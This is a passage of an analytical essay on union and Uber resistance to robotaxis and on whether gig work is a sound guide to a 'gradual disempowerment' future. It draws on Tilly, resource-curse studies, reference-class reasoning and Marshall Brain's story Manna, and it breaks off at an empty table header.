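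Union opposition was one of several reasons for the vote. Zachary Parker, who voted no, said he supported bringing autonomous vehicles to the city but worried about existing jobs. He had also heard from "our friends in labor" that vehicles for up to ten passengers might take riders from unionized public transport. Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, said the city couldn't be a guinea pig for a technology still in its test phase. According to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, the members who voted against the bill also wanted more work on how the cars would handle motorcades and protests. Parker's comments show that at least one of the three members whose votes stopped the bill had heard the unions' case.

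Ibrahim thinks the unions' success will lead to more deaths. Waymo's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles found 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over similar distances. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which doesn't run robotaxis, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. If these results hold up, drivers will find it harder to argue on safety grounds, and they'll have to ask the public to accept more crashes to protect their jobs.

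Massachusetts had a similar but quieter dispute. The governor's office had planned to legalize driverless ride services in an economic development bill. It dropped the idea in the spring of 2026, after the state's economic development secretary met labor leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) relays this account from the Boston Globe. The article describes a meeting, not the mass protest its headline suggests. Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". Companies may still test autonomous vehicles on the state's roads, but Fortune (2026) reported that state rules require a licensed human operator in the car.

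In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into pilot programs for driverless cars, for which each company would pay $1 million. She withdrew the plan in February 2026, before lawmakers had formally considered it. Streetsblog Empire State's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* credits the withdrawal to "an unusual alliance" of unions, safety campaigners and the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber backs. Two legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

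*Why unions are becoming a problem for self-driving cars* (Axios, 2025) lists seven more states where bills on autonomous vehicles have failed: Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois. Axios says union leaders are blocking such legislation in many states, but it doesn't explain each defeat, and most bills in American legislatures fail anyway. It also reports that a Teamsters branch in Boston joined a coalition behind a proposed ordinance that Waymo says would effectively ban its driverless cars.

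The three clearest victories all came in places where robotaxis needed a change in the law before they could start. Drivers there could win by persuading a governor to drop a plan or three councilmembers to vote no. Drivers in Atlanta need lawmakers to act against a service that is already legal and has customers who might object. So their weaker results don't prove that they lost influence because Waymo took some of their work. A better test would be a state where a drivers' union blocked robotaxis, robotaxis arrived anyway a few years later, and the same union then asked for a cap.

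### Why Uber sides with its drivers

Uber has an interest in slowing a driverless rival, even though it plans to offer robotaxis too. It connects passengers with drivers, nearly all of whom are human for now, while Waymo owns a fleet and can sell rides through its own app. If cities fill with Waymos, Uber could lose passengers long before it has enough robotaxis to compete, and its drivers could lose fares. The company and its drivers therefore both gain from delay, although they disagree about how to divide each fare.

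Uber's proposed solution is a "hybrid network", in which human drivers and robotaxis work through the same app. In a May policy paper, Uber (2026) accepted that autonomous vehicles "could also mean less work for many drivers over the long run" and argued for a gradual transition. As Gizmodo's *Uber, Fearing Getting Uber-ed, Finally Sides With Driver Unions* noted, the paper also reported signs of lower hourly earnings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo competes through its own app. Khosrowshahi's more positive account of drivers' earnings concerns Atlanta and Austin, where passengers book Waymos through Uber. Both claims may be true, but together they also support the hybrid network, the arrangement that suits Uber best.

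Uber gives practical reasons too. It says human drivers will still have to cover sudden peaks in demand and places robotaxis can't reach. It also argues that drivers go home when there are few passengers, while a purely driverless fleet might fill the streets with empty cars, according to Exame's *Temendo rivais que operam robotaxis, Uber pede lei em defesa dos motoristas* (2026). Waymo's many empty miles in California give some support to the worry about empty cars. But a city could charge for empty miles without making every company employ human drivers.

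Uber wanted New Jersey law to require a hybrid network of human drivers and driverless cars. WIRED's Aarian Marshall obtained documents showing that an Uber lobbyist had circulated draft language requiring human drivers to provide 85% of rides, for three years, on any platform that offered driverless service. eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) credits WIRED with the story and adds that the pending bill doesn't contain the provision. The report appears to be accurate, but New Jersey has not adopted the quota.

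The bill, S1677, would set up a three-year pilot for driverless vehicles and require each one to have cameras and two other kinds of sensor that Tesla's current cars lack. It was still in a Senate committee in November 2026, according to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*.

The 85% rule would have restricted Waymo much more than Uber. For every three robotaxi rides, a company would need to provide 17 with a human driver. If Waymo wanted to provide 9,000 robotaxi rides a week in New Jersey, it would first have to find human drivers for another 51,000 rides, or put its cars on the app of a company that already had drivers. If robotaxis made up the same share of Uber's trips in New Jersey as they do worldwide, Uber could increase that share thirtyfold before it reached the limit.

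Greg Rogers of the think tank The Innovation Majority called Uber's plan attempted "regulatory capture", in which a company gets the government to write rules in its favor. The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules* argues that the rule would force Uber's rivals to go through Uber. Uber told WIRED that it wasn't targeting anyone and wouldn't apologize for advocating a hybrid future. Drivers could benefit from the rule whatever Uber's motives, at least for three years.

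Unions have accepted Uber's help without trusting it much. Manny Pastreich, the president of 32BJ, told the Financial Times that his union was on the same side as Uber in some places and had slowed the next steps toward autonomous vehicles. The union also pointed out that Uber doesn't defend human drivers in more than 20 states, including California, Nevada and Texas, where robotaxis face less opposition, according to a summary in Ekonomim's *Uber ve taksi şirketleri Waymo'ya karşı savaş başlattı!*. NTV's *Taksicilerin ezeli düşmanıydı, Uber ortak rakiplerine karşı sürücü sendikalarıyla ittifak kurdu* (2026) cites Financial Times reporting in which a former Uber executive said that drivers have to lose for autonomous vehicles to spread, and that Uber's aim is to get through the transition.

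Uber's support for drivers has limits. The company was slowing robotaxis in states where Waymo might get ahead, while adding them in Las Vegas, where it could offer its own. In December 2026, Uber and its partner Motional removed the safety drivers from their robotaxis there. According to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, a passenger who orders an ordinary UberX may now get a driverless car at no extra cost, though anyone can still choose a human driver.

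### Does organized resistance change the forecast?

The campaigns against robotaxis give some support to Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, who thinks scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would fight back. He argues that every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes matters worse. For example, AI takes over some work, which makes its owners richer, which helps them spread more AI. He wants scenarios to also include loops that work in the opposite direction. For instance, robotaxis take fares from drivers, the drivers join a union, and the union persuades a legislature to keep robotaxis out.

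Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. He accepts that the direct effects of these protests were often short-lived and doesn't claim that they stopped the machines, but he argues that people rarely watch a technology destroy their livelihoods without organizing against it. He thinks today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but could grow quickly if displaced workers joined forces with people with other complaints, such as surveillance.

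He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment that becomes global and permanent. Robotaxis have spread unevenly even within the United States. Waymo's fully commercial service was available in Phoenix in 2020 but still wasn't in Boston in late 2026.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, predates Jedlička's critique but contains a reply to this kind of objection. It argues that economic power also shapes government policy and public opinion. People who want to stop AI from displacing them would have to act through legislatures and media that the owners of AI can influence, and those owners would have more money to do so each year. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper briefly mentions conflict, but objects to its assumption that an AI-equipped security apparatus could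 contain a revolution.

Waymo has begun to spend money on political influence. It funds and advises A Better Road Forward, a new advocacy group in New York whose advisory board includes a former city council speaker and a former head of the state's motor vehicles department. Waymo says the group's leaders speak for themselves. The company also spent more than $1 million lobbying the federal government between April and June 2026, about as much as Uber and more than double its own spending a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026).

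Federal lobbying could undo what unions have won in the states. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, representatives of Waymo and Tesla called for national rules on autonomous vehicles. Such rules could override some state laws, depending on how Congress wrote them. Senators disagree about how much power the states should keep. A union that can persuade three members of a council committee may have much less influence over the Senate.

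So far the campaigns support Jedlička's claim that people resist and that their resistance can change how quickly a technology spreads, but they don't yet show that resistance changes the final outcome. The longest of these delays is short compared with the decades over which Kulveit and colleagues' scenario might unfold. Waymo has also barely tested how much political influence its money can buy. It spent only about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it backs spent more than $15 million on another measure.

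The resistance has also depended on companies still needing drivers. The App Drivers Union represents 70,000 people because that many people drive for a living in Massachusetts, at least part of the time. If robotaxis replaced most of them, the former drivers could still vote, but they would be scattered across other jobs or out of work, and their fares would no longer fund a union. Uber would also have less reason to help them. A drivers' campaign in 2036 might therefore be much weaker than one in 2026, even if just as many people were angry about robotaxis.

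That argument isn't conclusive, because displaced workers can find other allies. Most American drivers who are citizens can also vote, which the Luddites couldn't. If AI threatened accountants, translators and nurses at the same time as drivers, the workers demanding protection might far outnumber any union drivers could form. Robotaxis can't test the part of the disempowerment argument about whether a government would have to listen, because no state depends on taxi drivers for much of its revenue.

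### Taxes, soldiers and rights

Historians have long linked people's rights to what their rulers needed from them. Sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) traces this connection through a thousand years of European war. Wars became more expensive, so rulers needed more taxes and soldiers. Their subjects often refused, hid their goods or rebelled. Rulers crushed many of these revolts, but it was easier to bargain with people who could keep resisting. The bargains gave some subjects representation in assemblies, protection in the courts and eventually services such as pensions.

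Rulers came to depend on more of their people when mass armies replaced hired soldiers. A king who hired Swiss mercenaries needed money and a few bankers, but a government that conscripts a large share of its young men needs a population that will turn up, fight and keep the factories running. Tilly saw much of modern citizenship as the result of bargains between rulers and the people they depended on, though few of those who made the bargains intended to create it.

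Tilly's earlier essay *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) describes what can happen when rulers don't have to bargain with their subjects. Many newly independent states in the twentieth century received weapons and military training from foreign powers, so their armies could become strong without first winning the population's cooperation. These armies often overshadowed every other organization in the country. Tilly wasn't writing about AI, but an army of machines could free a government from the need to bargain in a similar way.

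Tilly's history also includes rulers who needed people badly and gave them very little. Russia's tsars relied on enormous numbers of serfs as soldiers and taxpayers, who had few rights for centuries. Tilly explained the difference partly by where rulers could find resources. In regions with rich trading cities, they had to bargain with merchants who controlled the money and could take it elsewhere. In Russia, they relied on landlords who could force peasants to work and hand over recruits. Being needed gave people power only if they could withhold what the ruler wanted, and a serf tied to an estate usually couldn't.

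Gig workers are free to leave, unlike serfs, but they have a similar problem when someone else can immediately take their place. Tilly's account therefore fits a modest version of Kulveit and colleagues' premise, that relying on people makes concessions possible but doesn't guarantee them. His account is also one interpretation of a complicated history. Religion, ideas about equality and the example of other countries influenced rights as well, and there is no way to test how much difference Europe's wars made.

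### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine predict that AGI will reverse this process, because governments and companies will no longer depend on educated, healthy people for their income. They call the problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the theory that oil or mineral wealth often makes a country's government worse.

A government that gets most of its income from oil is called a rentier state, because it collects money from a resource as a landlord collects rent. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year and raises $80 billion of it by taxing what its people earn and buy. If half of them stopped working or refused to pay, it would lose $40 billion. If it instead raised $90 billion from oil and $10 billion from its people, the same protest would cost it $5 billion. It could probably wait for the protesters to give up, and it could use some of the oil money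 to pay the police.

Drago and Laine don't think people will inevitably lose political influence when their labor is needed less. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with excellent public services, which they attribute to its strong existing institutions. The example is encouraging, but Norway still needed its people, who kept working and paying high taxes as the oil money came in. Drago and Laine recommend strengthening democratic institutions before AGI arrives and developing AI that makes people more productive, so that power stays more widely distributed.

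The Gulf monarchies complicate the prediction that powerful actors will stop investing in people. Kuwait, for instance, uses its oil income to give citizens health care, education and government jobs. Rulers may spend generously to keep the public content even if they don't need its taxes. Citizens can live well with limited power over who governs them, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. The many foreign workers who do much of the labor in these countries generally receive far less, and the state can send them home even though it needs their work.

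### Does oil income weaken democracy?

The best-known statistical test of the resource curse is the political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether the value of a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He accounted for the country's earlier score, its average income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

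Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. He estimated that being as dependent as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a 10-point democracy scale. The effect also appeared outside the Middle East, and other mineral exports had a similar effect.

He considered three explanations and found at least some support for each. Oil-rich governments tax their people lightly and spend freely, which reduces the demand for a say in government. They can also afford larger security forces. The third explanation is closest to the disempowerment argument. When a country gets rich from oil, fewer of its people may move into the factory and office jobs that elsewhere helped workers organize and press for democracy. The country can therefore become wealthy without most people gaining the bargaining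 power that usually comes with economic growth.

But countries with a lot of oil also differ in other ways. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil. One has a $200 billion economy, so oil exports are 5% of it. The other has a long history of corrupt rule that has left it with a $20 billion economy, so the same exports are 50%. If the second country is also less democratic, comparing the two would make oil seem to be the cause, although corrupt rule could have caused both the dictatorship and the dependence on oil.

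Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to solve this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. If oil causes dictatorship, Venezuela should have become less democratic as its oil income rose. They also checked whether oil producers fell behind neighbors that had little oil, because a country can become more democratic and still fall behind the rest of its region. They found no sign that greater reliance on resources made countries more authoritarian, and many of their calculations suggested that it made them slightly more democratic.

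Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies owned much of the oil industry in developing countries and kept a large part of the profits. During the 1970s, many governments took over the industry or forced the companies to accept much worse terms, and oil prices rose steeply. Andersen and Ross looked separately at the years after about 1980 and found that oil wealth had made dictatorships considerably less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo had averaged over two centuries, which combined a long period when most governments received little oil money with a short one when they received a great deal.

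This explanation is plausible because the effect appears when the theory predicts, once the money reaches the government. But it leaves a much shorter period to study. After 1980 many dictatorships with little oil became democracies, especially in Latin America and eastern Europe, while most of the large oil producers did not. These transitions were largely a single wave in which countries influenced one another. The end of Soviet control explains much of what happened in eastern Europe, regardless of how its governments were funded.

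The result is also about dictatorships that stay in power, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about democracies that stop responding to their citizens. Evidence that oil helps a king avoid elections doesn't show that an established democracy would decay if its income came from machines. Norway's experience with oil suggests that it might not, at least while most people still have jobs. No country has combined free elections with an economy that could run without its population, so the data don't include the most important case.

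Another difference is that oil money in these countries goes mainly to the government, while the profits of AI would go first to private companies. If Andersen and Ross are right that it matters who receives the money, a government that taxed those companies might resemble an oil state. A government that did not tax them could be short of money and under pressure to give them what they wanted. Neither government would depend much on ordinary workers, but people hoping to regain influence would face a powerful state in the first case and powerful companies in the second.

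Robotaxi fees could create a small dependence of this kind. The D.C. bill would have charged operators a fee per mile, originally 15 cents, and split the money between public transport and job training. Waymo drove about 34 million miles in California between July and September 2026, so a 15-cent fee would have raised about $5 million there. A city that used such a fee to pay for buses would lose money if it later restricted robotaxis. The Atlanta union's transition fund would have a similar problem, because it would grow only while passengers kept choosing driverless cars.

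## Is gig work a misleading comparison or an early stage?

Gig work is a poor guide to how people would live once nobody needed their labor, because platforms still need drivers and couriers. It could still be an early stage on the way there, since an early stage can look very different from what it leads to.

People can use gig workers as evidence about the future in three ways, though this distinction is a reconstruction, since no published work seems to draw it for gig work. Take a Seattle courier who gets her jobs from an app, can't find a manager to argue with and makes about $16 an hour before tips. One person might see her as a sample of people whom software directs, and conclude that nurses and warehouse staff will have similar complaints once software directs them too. Another might see her as a sample of people whose labor nobody needs, and expect everyone to live on similar pay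 once machines do the work. A third might see her job as part of an early stage, in which companies learn to direct people with software before replacing them with machines.

### What each use has to show

Choosing between these uses is a version of the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that this problem affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide a decision. Most philosophers had usually seen it as a problem for accounts that define probability by counting cases, since the count depends on which cases we include. Hájek recommends treating all probabilities as conditional, so that we always ask how likely something is given some description. But he concedes that we still have to choose a description when we make a forecast.

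For gig work, let B stand for "people fare badly", D for "software directs them" and N for "the economy needs their labor". Records of couriers' pay and complaints can at best help us estimate

P(B | D and N),

the probability that people fare badly given that software directs them and the economy needs them. The disempowerment argument is about P(B | not N). More data on couriers would make the estimate of the first probability more precise, but we would still need a separate argument about how much N matters.

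If software will soon direct nurses and warehouse staff whom employers still need, P(B | D and N) is the relevant probability. But anyone who uses gig work to estimate it has to show that direction by software explains how couriers fare. If couriers' main problem is unpaid waiting, a warehouse worker with a fixed shift could take orders from software that controls the work just as closely and be much better off.

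Anyone who uses couriers as a sample of people whom nobody needs has to show that being needed makes little difference to couriers. On the early-stage view, people will later stop doing the work that software now directs. Showing this requires evidence of change over time, which a survey of drivers in a single year can't provide.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once. For instance, a platform that predicts which of a million drivers will quit can compare its predictions with what they do and correct its categories. The same tools can't solve the problem for a single case, which a world that no longer needs human labor would be.

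An argument by analogy doesn't need many cases, but *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) sets out two conditions it must meet. First, in the case we know about, there must be a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the further feature we want to infer. Second, there must be no known obstacle to the same connection holding in the new case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogy from 1934. The pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures. From these similarities, he guessed that meperidine might relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and people showed that it did. The drugs differ in some ways, but Schaumann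 knew of no difference that would have stopped meperidine from relieving pain.

Bartha's key test of an analogy is whether a known difference between the two cases plays an essential part in the original connection. Here the difference is that gig workers are still needed, and whether it is essential depends on what we are trying to infer. Couriers have trouble contesting decisions when they get only template replies, and this doesn't seem to come from being needed. A woman whom no employer needs would have much the same trouble with a program that stopped her welfare payments. But if we want to infer that people could win better terms by refusing to work, the difference is essential, because that threat depends entirely on their being needed.

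The philosopher John Norton, whom Bartha is criticizing, doubts that general tests like these are much use. He thinks each good analogy depends on some particular fact that covers both cases. When Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he inferred that they were mountaintops, because on earth the sun lights up peaks first. His inference depended on the fact that light and shadow work the same way in both places.

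We have no equally secure fact that connects couriers with people whom nobody needs. The obvious candidate, that people do well to the extent that others rely on them, is the premise of the disempowerment argument, so we can't assume it when we test that argument. Bartha replies to Norton that an analogy is often meant to help us find the shared fact, and gig work looks like that kind of case.

### Why the comparison can mislead

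The disempowerment argument is about people whose labor is no longer needed, but platforms still need couriers. They can pay couriers badly largely because so many people compete for each job. Couriers' poor treatment is therefore not evidence of how people would be treated if nobody needed their labor.

A driver probably earns $6 an hour because too many drivers are competing for work, not because human labor is no longer needed. Limiting the number of drivers could raise that pay, but it wouldn't help people whose labor was worth less to employers than a living wage.

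The comparison can also be too encouraging about whether people with little individual power can protect themselves from powerful companies. Drivers in Victoria have a contract, drivers in California have a path to one, and ministers in Telangana called emergency talks when drivers threatened to strike. But most of the lasting gains came through legislatures, labor boards and ministries. If governments respond less to people they no longer need, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, that help would weaken at about the time that strikes stopped working.

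A courier who loses a strike in 2026 can still appeal to a government whose budget depends on taxes on the wages of millions of other people. If machines replaced nearly everyone, the government would no longer depend on those wages, and people would lose that protection too. A successful campaign by gig workers today is therefore weak evidence about whether people could run the same campaign in that future.

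Kulveit and colleagues may be wrong about governments, but we can't tell from gig work, because every government involved still depended on its people. Couriers can also leave for other jobs, which people couldn't do if machines were cheaper in every occupation.

Because of these differences, gig workers are largely unsuitable as a sample of people whose labor nobody needs. They are a better sample of people directed by software, since many of those people will keep their jobs for years. Gig work could still be an early stage of a future that doesn't need human labor, because an early stage can look quite different from what follows it.

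### The case for an early stage

The most developed account of such a sequence is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, two researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They consider how physical production might grow once AI can do most thinking work. They call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They expect AI-directed human labor to come first, then fully autonomous robot factories, and later microscopic machines that build things.

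They expect people to work under AI before robots replace them because thinking is easier to automate than physical work. Offices produce huge numbers of documents and meeting notes that developers can use to train AI, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Computer work also avoids the unpredictability of the physical world. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design. For a while, then, AI could be better than any foreman at deciding what work needs doing, with few robots available to do it.

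People would do the physical work. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. AI could also coordinate large numbers of people on a complicated project and change the plan whenever someone fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar note that higher productivity might leave workers with less freedom, and they don't claim that the arrangement would be good for them.

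A gig platform already does some of this when it tracks thousands of drivers and directs each one to the next stop. But its software mostly doesn't manage how the driver gets from pickup to drop-off. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a system that would advise people on how to do the task itself, more like an expert supervisor working beside them all day.

They estimate that the directed phase could raise physical output about tenfold:

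| Source of the increase | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Ordinary workers become about as productive as the best | 2 times |
| Ordinary firms become about as well run as the best | 3 times |
| Office workers move into manual work | 2 times |

These multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. The first figure draws on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The last comes from doubling the number of workers rather than from higher productivity, so output per worker would rise about five- or sixfold.

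Drivers probably couldn't achieve anything like that. If a driver carries passengers for 30 minutes of every hour, perfect dispatching could at most double her trips, unless the trips became shorter or passengers shared rides. Traffic limits how fast she can go, even with perfect advice. Construction and other work where poor planning wastes people's time might have more room to improve.

The tenfold increase would happen only once. After that, companies that wanted more physical work would run into the limits of the human body, which would give them a strong reason to develop robots. People would do a shrinking share of the work, until they did only the tasks at which they had the strongest comparative advantage. Davidson and Hadshar think robots would eventually surpass people at every physical task. They add that none of this is inevitable, since people may choose to stop.

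In this sequence, gig work would come before the machines. The early-stage view is stronger if platforms also help bring those machines about, as horse-drawn streetcars built up routes and passengers for electric ones. There are signs that they do. Uber passengers in Las Vegas can order an ordinary ride and get a driverless car, and some platform workers record data that could help train machines. But Waymo built the leading robotaxi service with its own cars and app, so robotaxis didn't need a gig platform to get started.

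### The same sequence as a story

The sequence also appears in Marshall Brain's story *Manna* (2003), which begins in a fast-food restaurant in North Carolina. Manna is a management program that runs on a PC, and Brain writes that nobody thinks of it as a robot. Live Science's *It Has Come to This* describes how the program uses the cash registers to predict when the trash cans will fill up, and then talks employees through their work over headsets.

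Robotic Nation's *Straight out of Manna* (2006) reproduces a passage in which a restaurant chain first cuts more than 3,000 of its better-paid store employees, mostly managers and assistant managers, and saves nearly $100 million a year. It saves another $150 million because the remaining staff get more done.

Other employers then buy the program. It times how long people take to clean a restroom and tells them when they are slow. It fires people who are late too often and shares their records with other companies, so they struggle to find another job. At one supercenter, it routes workers so that they never meet and take their breaks separately. Brain's characters suspect this is meant to stop workers wasting time, but it would also make a union very hard to start.

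In a story Brain wrote six years before Uber existed, everyone with a headset makes the minimum wage. The stores can't run without these workers as a group, but plenty of unemployed people would take any one worker's place.

Later, computer vision improves and robots take over the jobs. The government moves the unemployed into vast windowless dormitories, where robots serve the meals. In Brain's fourth chapter, a resident tells the narrator, "The rich have no need for us anymore." Elections continue, but only candidates the rich support can get on the ballot, and security robots and surveillance make riots impossible.

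Brain's story shows how the early-stage view might work in practice, with the same company using the same software first to direct people and then to replace them. Because it is fiction, it isn't evidence that this sequence is likely. The workers in its second chapter can only obey or quit, and it leaves out later developments such as the union contract that drivers in Victoria can use to dispute a closed account.

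### Pay may rise first, and office jobs may go first

Drivers' pay might not fall steadily even if gig work is an early stage of disempowerment. Davidson and Hadshar say in a footnote that wages for physical work might rise during the directed phase, though this is less clear if many more people start doing it. Wages in several of Korinek and Suh's scenarios also rise before they collapse.

A few years of rising pay for couriers therefore wouldn't refute the early-stage view. But because that view fits both rising and falling pay, neither gives it much support. A better test is whether pay still recovers after drivers quit, as it did in 2021.

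A second possibility in the footnote is that pay could become more equal. When AI guides everyone through the job, experienced workers have less of an advantage over new ones, so employers can replace one with the other more easily. A courier who has spent five years learning which buildings have a back entrance would lose some of her advantage once every courier could get that information from software.

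Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking work before physical work, which would bring many more people into jobs like delivery. In the imaginary town described earlier, 1,000 workers are on an app and customers keep 600 of them busy. If the platform pays $20 for each hour on a job, the average worker makes $12 for each hour online. Suppose the town's offices then close because of AI, and another 1,000 people sign up. Even if demand for deliveries rises by half, only 900 of the 2,000 workers are busy at any time, and the average worker makes $9 for each hour online. The platform would have to pay almost $27 for each busy hour to bring the average back to $12.

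The couriers in this town have become more important as a group, because a strike would now stop 900 deliveries at a time instead of 600, and no robots could do the work. But each courier is easier to replace, and many of the newcomers have mortgages and can't afford to turn down work. They could win a lot by organizing, but they would be less likely to manage it.

The order in which jobs are automated also affects what gig work is an early stage of. If office jobs go first, an accountant may lose her job and start delivering groceries without software ever having gradually taken over the direction of her work. Copywriters and translators would then show earlier than couriers what happens to people when employers stop needing them. Some of those people would move into gig work until robots could do that too.

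So far, events haven't neatly followed Davidson and Hadshar's order. Robotaxis carry passengers in many cities while most office workers still have jobs, probably because driving is a fairly narrow task on which companies have spent many years and billions of dollars. A courier who has to find the right staircase and get past a locked door may keep her job much longer than a driver. Brain imagines yet another order, in which fast-food managers lose their jobs first and restaurant workers later, while the narrator, a teacher who becomes an administrator, keeps his job longer than most people.

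Gig work may therefore not be a single stage. Drivers could become unnecessary before many office workers do, and couriers some time after those office workers.

### Do today's harms set a minimum for later ones?

Even if gig workers are very different from people whom nobody needs, we may be able to infer something from one to the other. The argument, again a reconstruction, goes like this:

1. Being needed gives couriers some leverage.
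2. Having leverage makes them better off, or at least no worse off.
3. Couriers fare badly in some ways even with it.
4. If they lost it and nothing else changed, they would fare at least as badly.

In the earlier notation, P(B | D and not N) would be at least as high as P(B | D and N). Gig workers' gains wouldn't carry over in the same way, because they won those gains with leverage that people in the later case wouldn't have, so the inference from present to later conditions holds only for harms.

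A difference between two cases can make an inference from one to the other stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. They give us more reason to expect life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago than today, because they survive in spite of the cold and ancient Mars was probably warmer. This holds even though the climate of Mars today is more like Antarctica's. Similarly, couriers have little say over their pay in spite of being needed, so we have more reason to expect the same of people whose labor isn't needed.

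The argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing else changes. Some of what couriers dislike happens because a company wants their work. A platform tracks a courier's location, scores her and keeps her waiting unpaid in a car park because it wants her ready for the next order. If she retired, she would lose her leverage over the platform, but these troubles would end too. The residents of Brain's dormitories have no headsets and nobody times them. They are confined and powerless, which is worse, but a different kind of harm. Low income and a lack of say over the rules might therefore set a minimum for later harms, but timed tasks and anxiety about ratings don't.

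Income could also stop depending on work. *Gradual Disempowerment* allows that people might stay well off through capital ownership, government redistribution or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. A courier who makes $16 an hour for 30 hours a week earns $480. If a machine took her job and the government paid her $600 a week, she would have $120 more each week and her evenings free. Her low pay today would then not show that she would be at least as badly off later.

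Owning shares could do the same, but her wages come to about $25,000 a year, and at a return of 5% she would need $500,000 of shares to replace them. Few couriers have anything close to that. Many own a car, which loses value every year and would lose it faster if robots did the deliveries.

The inference is stronger as a claim about influence, at least where people live on public payments. A courier can refuse to deliver, but someone on a basic income does no work that the treasury needs and so has none to withhold. If officials cut her payment from $600 to $400, she would have to rely on her vote and other people's sympathy. Couriers who jointly owned the delivery robots would be in a much stronger position, since they could set the rules the software applied to people. In the second half of *Manna*, members of an Australian community own the robots in common and live very well.

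Retired people show that individuals can do well without an employer who needs them. Many rich countries pay them decent pensions, and politicians there take their votes seriously. But younger workers fund much of those pensions, and they expect to draw their own later. Retirement is therefore good evidence about how people who aren't needed can fare while others still work, but much weaker evidence about a society that needs almost no human labor.

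The minimum also applies only when comparing the same people at two different times. An accountant who loses her job won't necessarily be as badly off as a courier is now, because couriers are among the least protected workers in most countries, and she may have savings, a house and a partner who still works.

Some of the gains gig workers have won could outlast their bargaining power. Seattle's minimum pay applies to each task, so it doesn't help a courier who has no tasks, and Victoria's right to dispute a closed account is no use to a worker the platform no longer needs. Telangana's welfare fund is different because its money comes from a levy on transactions. Customers would still pay for deliveries made by robots, so the fund could keep growing and support former workers, as long as lawmakers applied the levy to those orders and let those workers claim from it. Workers who expect robots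 to replace them may do better to seek payments like these than a higher rate for each job.

The comparison still supports a narrower conclusion. If people lose their leverage and get neither a share of ownership nor reliable payments, they are unlikely to have more income or more say over the rules than couriers in a similar position have now. Even this assumes that leverage helps couriers, and the strikes that won them very little suggest that it may not help much.

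### Predictions for cities where robotaxis spread

The three uses of gig work lead to different expectations for drivers as robotaxis take more rides. If software direction is what matters, drivers should fare much the same in cities with and without robotaxis, as long as the same app directs them and each has a similar amount of work. If gig workers already resemble people whose labor nobody needs, robotaxis should change little, because drivers have no leverage left to lose. If gig work is an early stage, drivers should lose the most leverage where robotaxis spread fastest.

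Some evidence already counts against the view that nobody needs drivers. Uber spent $250 million to bring American drivers back in 2021, and Telangana's government called emergency talks over a strike. Choosing between the other two views is harder because Gridwise's figures on pay and fees in robotaxi cities are compatible with both. The clearest evidence would come from comparing two cities with the same app and similar job markets, one with many robotaxis and one with none. An influx of displaced office workers could lower drivers' pay in both cities, but a strike should stop a smaller share of rides in the city with robotaxis.

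None of the works discussed here makes all the predictions in this table, which puts their arguments together:

| What gig workers are taken to represent | Pay as robotaxis spread | Strikes as robotaxis spread | Laws as robotaxis spread |
|---|---|---|---|
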